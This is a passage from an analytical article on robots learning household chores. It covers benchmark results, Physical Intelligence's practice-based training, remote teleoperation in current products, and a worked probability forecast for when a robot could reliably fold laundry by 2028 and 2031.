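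General-purpose models can do some of these chores too. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot through software tools on 14 chores. It met 63.9% of the goals, compared with 10.8% for their own model. They had picked those chores because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage. In another team's test, described by He and colleagues, Astra attempted all 100 chores once and completed 37%. Preparing and running it took over 400 minutes per chore on average, which is far too slow for a task like clearing a table.

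### Tests on real robots

Physical robots have done better than 12% on some chores, but mostly on short ones at a table. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tested models on real robot arms. The best model was π0.5, from Sergey Levine's company Physical Intelligence, with an average success rate of 43.7%. It put shoes on a rack in 90% of attempts, folded a dishcloth in 20%, cleaned a dining table in 10%, and failed every time it tried to make a vegetarian sandwich.

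The Shanghai researchers also tested π0.5, along with their own model, on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts per task. π0.5 succeeded 26.7% of the time and their own model 57.9%. An outside team might find a smaller difference, since the researchers ran the tests themselves. The results still suggest that a robot's success rate depends heavily on which chores the tester picks and who trains the model for them.

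### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence has published the most detailed account of robots that improve at chores through data feedback. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with a model that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had it practise:

1. The robot attempts the chore many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an expert takes control to correct a mistake.
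2. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain until the robot succeeds.
3. The training software uses those estimates to label each action as better or worse than a set threshold.
4. The robot's model learns from all the attempts, with the labels attached. When it next does the chore, the software asks it for actions of the better kind.

The label depends on a quantity called the advantage. Suppose the second network predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction had been 380, the advantage would have been −30. This lets the model learn from the good parts of a failed attempt. It also helps the model learn to work faster, because the advantage can identify slow stretches in a successful attempt.

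| Chore and time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 600, without corrections | Success above 90%; 50% more items an hour |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Failures roughly halved; more than twice as many items an hour |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Success above 90%; failures roughly halved; more than twice as many drinks an hour |
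| Assemble, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 1,200 without corrections, 720 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice as many boxes an hour |

If every practice attempt in the second row had lasted the full 500 seconds, the total would be about 100 hours. That is very little practice for such a large gain, though the robots also learned from a much larger set of demonstrations. The robots could also work for long stretches. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

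Physical Intelligence measured the results itself, using human raters. It also relied on people to judge the practice attempts and put everything back in place between them, and a family would not want to do either job a few hundred times.

Practice can also teach a robot to recover from mistakes. In the Shanghai experiments, after a coffee-making robot failed at one step with the paper filter, it succeeded in 14 of 100 further attempts. After it failed at another step, it succeeded in 8 of 100. When the researchers added a small network that took account of what had gone wrong, those figures rose to 94 and 82. A household robot needs this ability more than a factory robot does, because there may be nobody there to put the filter back.

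### Which robots are in use, and who is controlling them

In spring 2026, Stanford HAI found many humanoid robots on the market but few doing regular work. The Norwegian company 1X had a waiting list for its household robot, NEO, and planned to deliver it in the US in 2026 for about $20,000 or $499 a month. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) notes that 1X had shown NEO watering plants, apparently with a person controlling it.

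Remote control was common elsewhere too. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but remote operators had to step in for many unusual cases. In China, AgiBot had people remotely operate about 100 humanoids for up to 17 hours a day. This could produce 1,700 hours of recordings daily, nearly as much as the 1,950 hours of demonstrations in the whole 2026 BEHAVIOR contest.

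Recordings of a person operating a robot are demonstrations rather than data feedback. If the operator steps in only when the robot gets stuck, the recordings provide both, because they show the robot's mistake and a way to correct it. A company can gain a lot from putting an unfinished robot in people's homes, provided the robot tries each chore first. If staff operate the robot for most of the work from the start, the company is mainly paying for more demonstrations.

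The best evidence of robots doing useful work comes from laundries. According to Rivière and Denain, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels are flat and similar to one another, so folding them is far easier than folding a family's laundry.

### The five premises applied to laundry

Laundry folding is a good chore to forecast because there is better evidence on it than on most others. Among past cases, warehouse picking is similar in some ways, and robots there handle thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability. But companies can design a warehouse around the robot, so their success there is weak evidence of how well a robot would cope with an unfamiliar bedroom. Driving involves as much variety as working in a home, and it took fourteen years, but as Levine pointed out, mistakes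 in a home are less serious than mistakes on the road. The crossing time for laundry should therefore be shorter than for driving.

The amount of data depends mainly on how many robots companies can place in homes. A thousand robots that each fold ten items a day would produce 10,000 attempts a day, more than thirteen times the practice Physical Intelligence used for varied laundry. It seems plausible that a thousand people would buy one at $20,000. But some buyers will refuse to send a company video from their bedrooms, and owners may leave a robot that folds badly switched off most of the time.

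Success is fairly easy to recognise, as in Levine's T-shirt example, and a camera can photograph the result. Physical Intelligence still used human raters, who in one experiment counted a shirt as correctly folded only if the collar faced up. After practice, the robot met that standard 97% of the time. A household may have other preferences, such as rolled socks, and may refold things without telling the robot.

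It is harder to estimate how fast failures will fall. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots have a success rate of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. To reach 95% on the harder items, the robots would have to fail a fifth as often. If they follow the learning curve described earlier, with no floor on the error, they would need about 214 times as much data if b is 0.3. Starting from 737 practice attempts, that is about 158,000 attempts, which a fleet of a thousand robots could supply in 16 days. If b is 0.1, they would need about 7 billion attempts, which would take the same fleet roughly 2,000 years.

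A single halving of the failure rate isn't enough to tell which value is closer, especially because the robot had already learned from demonstrations. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that home data is as useful as supervised practice. But for laundry, the steepness of the curve matters far more than whether companies sell one thousand or ten thousand robots.

The remaining premise is that a good score means the work is done. Households can tolerate slow robots better than factories can. At 500 seconds per item, folding a basket of 30 items takes just over four hours, which is fine while everyone is out. Rivière and Denain think a robot that handled laundry folding and cleaning with over 90% reliability could find a large market even at $20,000. Folding alone is worth much less, since someone still has to empty the dryer and put the clothes away. People also might not want a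 robot that folds 95% of items well but occasionally tears one.

### Extrapolating, or reasoning from what the task requires

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, distinguishes two ways to forecast AI progress. One is to extend the trend in what AI systems can already do. The other is to work out what a task requires, such as data, computing power and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and whether developers can supply it. He thinks extending the trend often works better for tasks that AI already does with at least minimal competence, while reasoning from requirements works better for tasks it does very poorly or not at all.

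Extrapolation is probably now useful for predicting robots' progress at folding laundry, but it is not yet useful for cooking, because there is almost no trend to extrapolate. Rivière and Denain found robots that could grill meat or make an omelette, but none that had attempted a pasta dish from start to finish or shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few examples.

Extrapolation needs care even for chores with a trend. A straight line through the top team's 12.4% in 2025 and the second team's 41.2% in 2026 would pass 95% in 2028. But Erdil warns that benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines, and the two results come from contests with different rules.

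His other method starts from the human brain, which shows a task can be done with limited resources. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30. That gives a training budget of 10^24 operations, which the largest AI models had passed by about 2023. A billion seconds is also about 280,000 hours of experience. Physical Intelligence's tens of thousands of hours fall short, but a thousand robots working eight hours a day would reach that total in five weeks.

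On this account, developers lack a learning method as efficient as the brain's. Erdil expects this to matter most for seeing and moving, because evolution has had so long to improve these abilities in people, and least for scientific reasoning. That is a reason to expect AI to reach human level later at chores than at mathematics. The reason is weaker for laundry than for chores in general, because a laundry robot can be useful without hands as good as a person's. It can take ten times as long and try again when it drops something.

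### A worked forecast

The forecast needs a definite test, because a company could claim success with one tidy room and a pile of T-shirts:

- **Bar:** reliable replacement for the person who folds the laundry. The robot may take up to ten times as long as an average person, the limit Rivière and Denain use.
- **Test:** an independent group takes the robot to 20 homes that supplied none of its training data. In each, it folds 50 clean items from the household's own washing, including towels, trousers, sweaters and sheets. Nobody helps, either in the room or remotely.
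- **Pass:** the households accept at least 950 of the 1,000 items without refolding them, including at least 45 of the 50 in 18 or more of the homes. The robot damages nothing.
- **Start date:** the end of 2026, when household deliveries should have begun on 1X's schedule. The deadlines are the end of 2028 and the end of 2031.

The base rate comes from 32 tasks that researchers listed in 2016. AI had achieved four of them by the end of 2021 and ten by February 2023. At a constant rate, those counts imply a 5–11% chance of AI achieving a given task within two years and an 11–24% chance within five. The forecast starts near the middle of each range, at 8% for two years and 20% for five.

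Each premise then multiplies the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance. All the multipliers are judgements, and a reasonable person could choose others.

| Step | Multiplier | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | none | 8% | 20% |
| The past cases resemble the new task | 6 | 34% | 60% |
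| The system will get data on the task | 0.5 for 2028, 1 for 2031 | 21% | 60% |
| The data show what a good result is | 1.5 | 28% | 69% |
| Error falls fast enough | 1.5 | 37% | 77% |
| A human-level score means human-level work | 0.5 | 23% | 63% |

The multiplier is 6 because robots can already fold most T-shirts and have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, whereas many tasks on the 2016 list were far from solved when the count began. The multiplier for data by 2028 is low to allow for a slow start to sales. The last multiplier allows for sheets, bad lighting, pets and other things missing from a practice table. Some of the evidence counts towards more than one premise, so combining the multipliers may make the forecast overconfident.

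Halving any one multiplier lowers the chance to 13% within two years and 46% within five, and doubling one raises it to 37% and 77%. These ranges are a fair but rough summary. People are most likely to disagree about the multiplier of 6. Someone who thinks laundry is no closer to being solved than the average task was in 2016 would replace it with 1 and get 5% and 22%.

The start date also matters. Physical Intelligence already had data feedback on laundry by November 2025, and counting from then would move the deadlines to November 2027 and November 2030. If the chance grows steadily between the dates in the table, it would be about 10% by November 2027 and 48% by November 2030.

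Published forecasts are only loosely comparable. In September 2025, Levine gave a median of five years for a robot that could run a whole house. Such a robot would presumably fold the laundry, so his forecast implies a chance above 50% of passing this test by September 2030, while the table implies slightly less than 50%. He knows the technology well but also co-founded a company that depends on it. In March 2025, Erdil roughly estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he thought was probably too low. Human-level AI requires a far wider range of abilities than one chore, so its probability should be lower. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2021 for a laundry-folding robot, which is a good reason not to trust anyone's date for this task too much.
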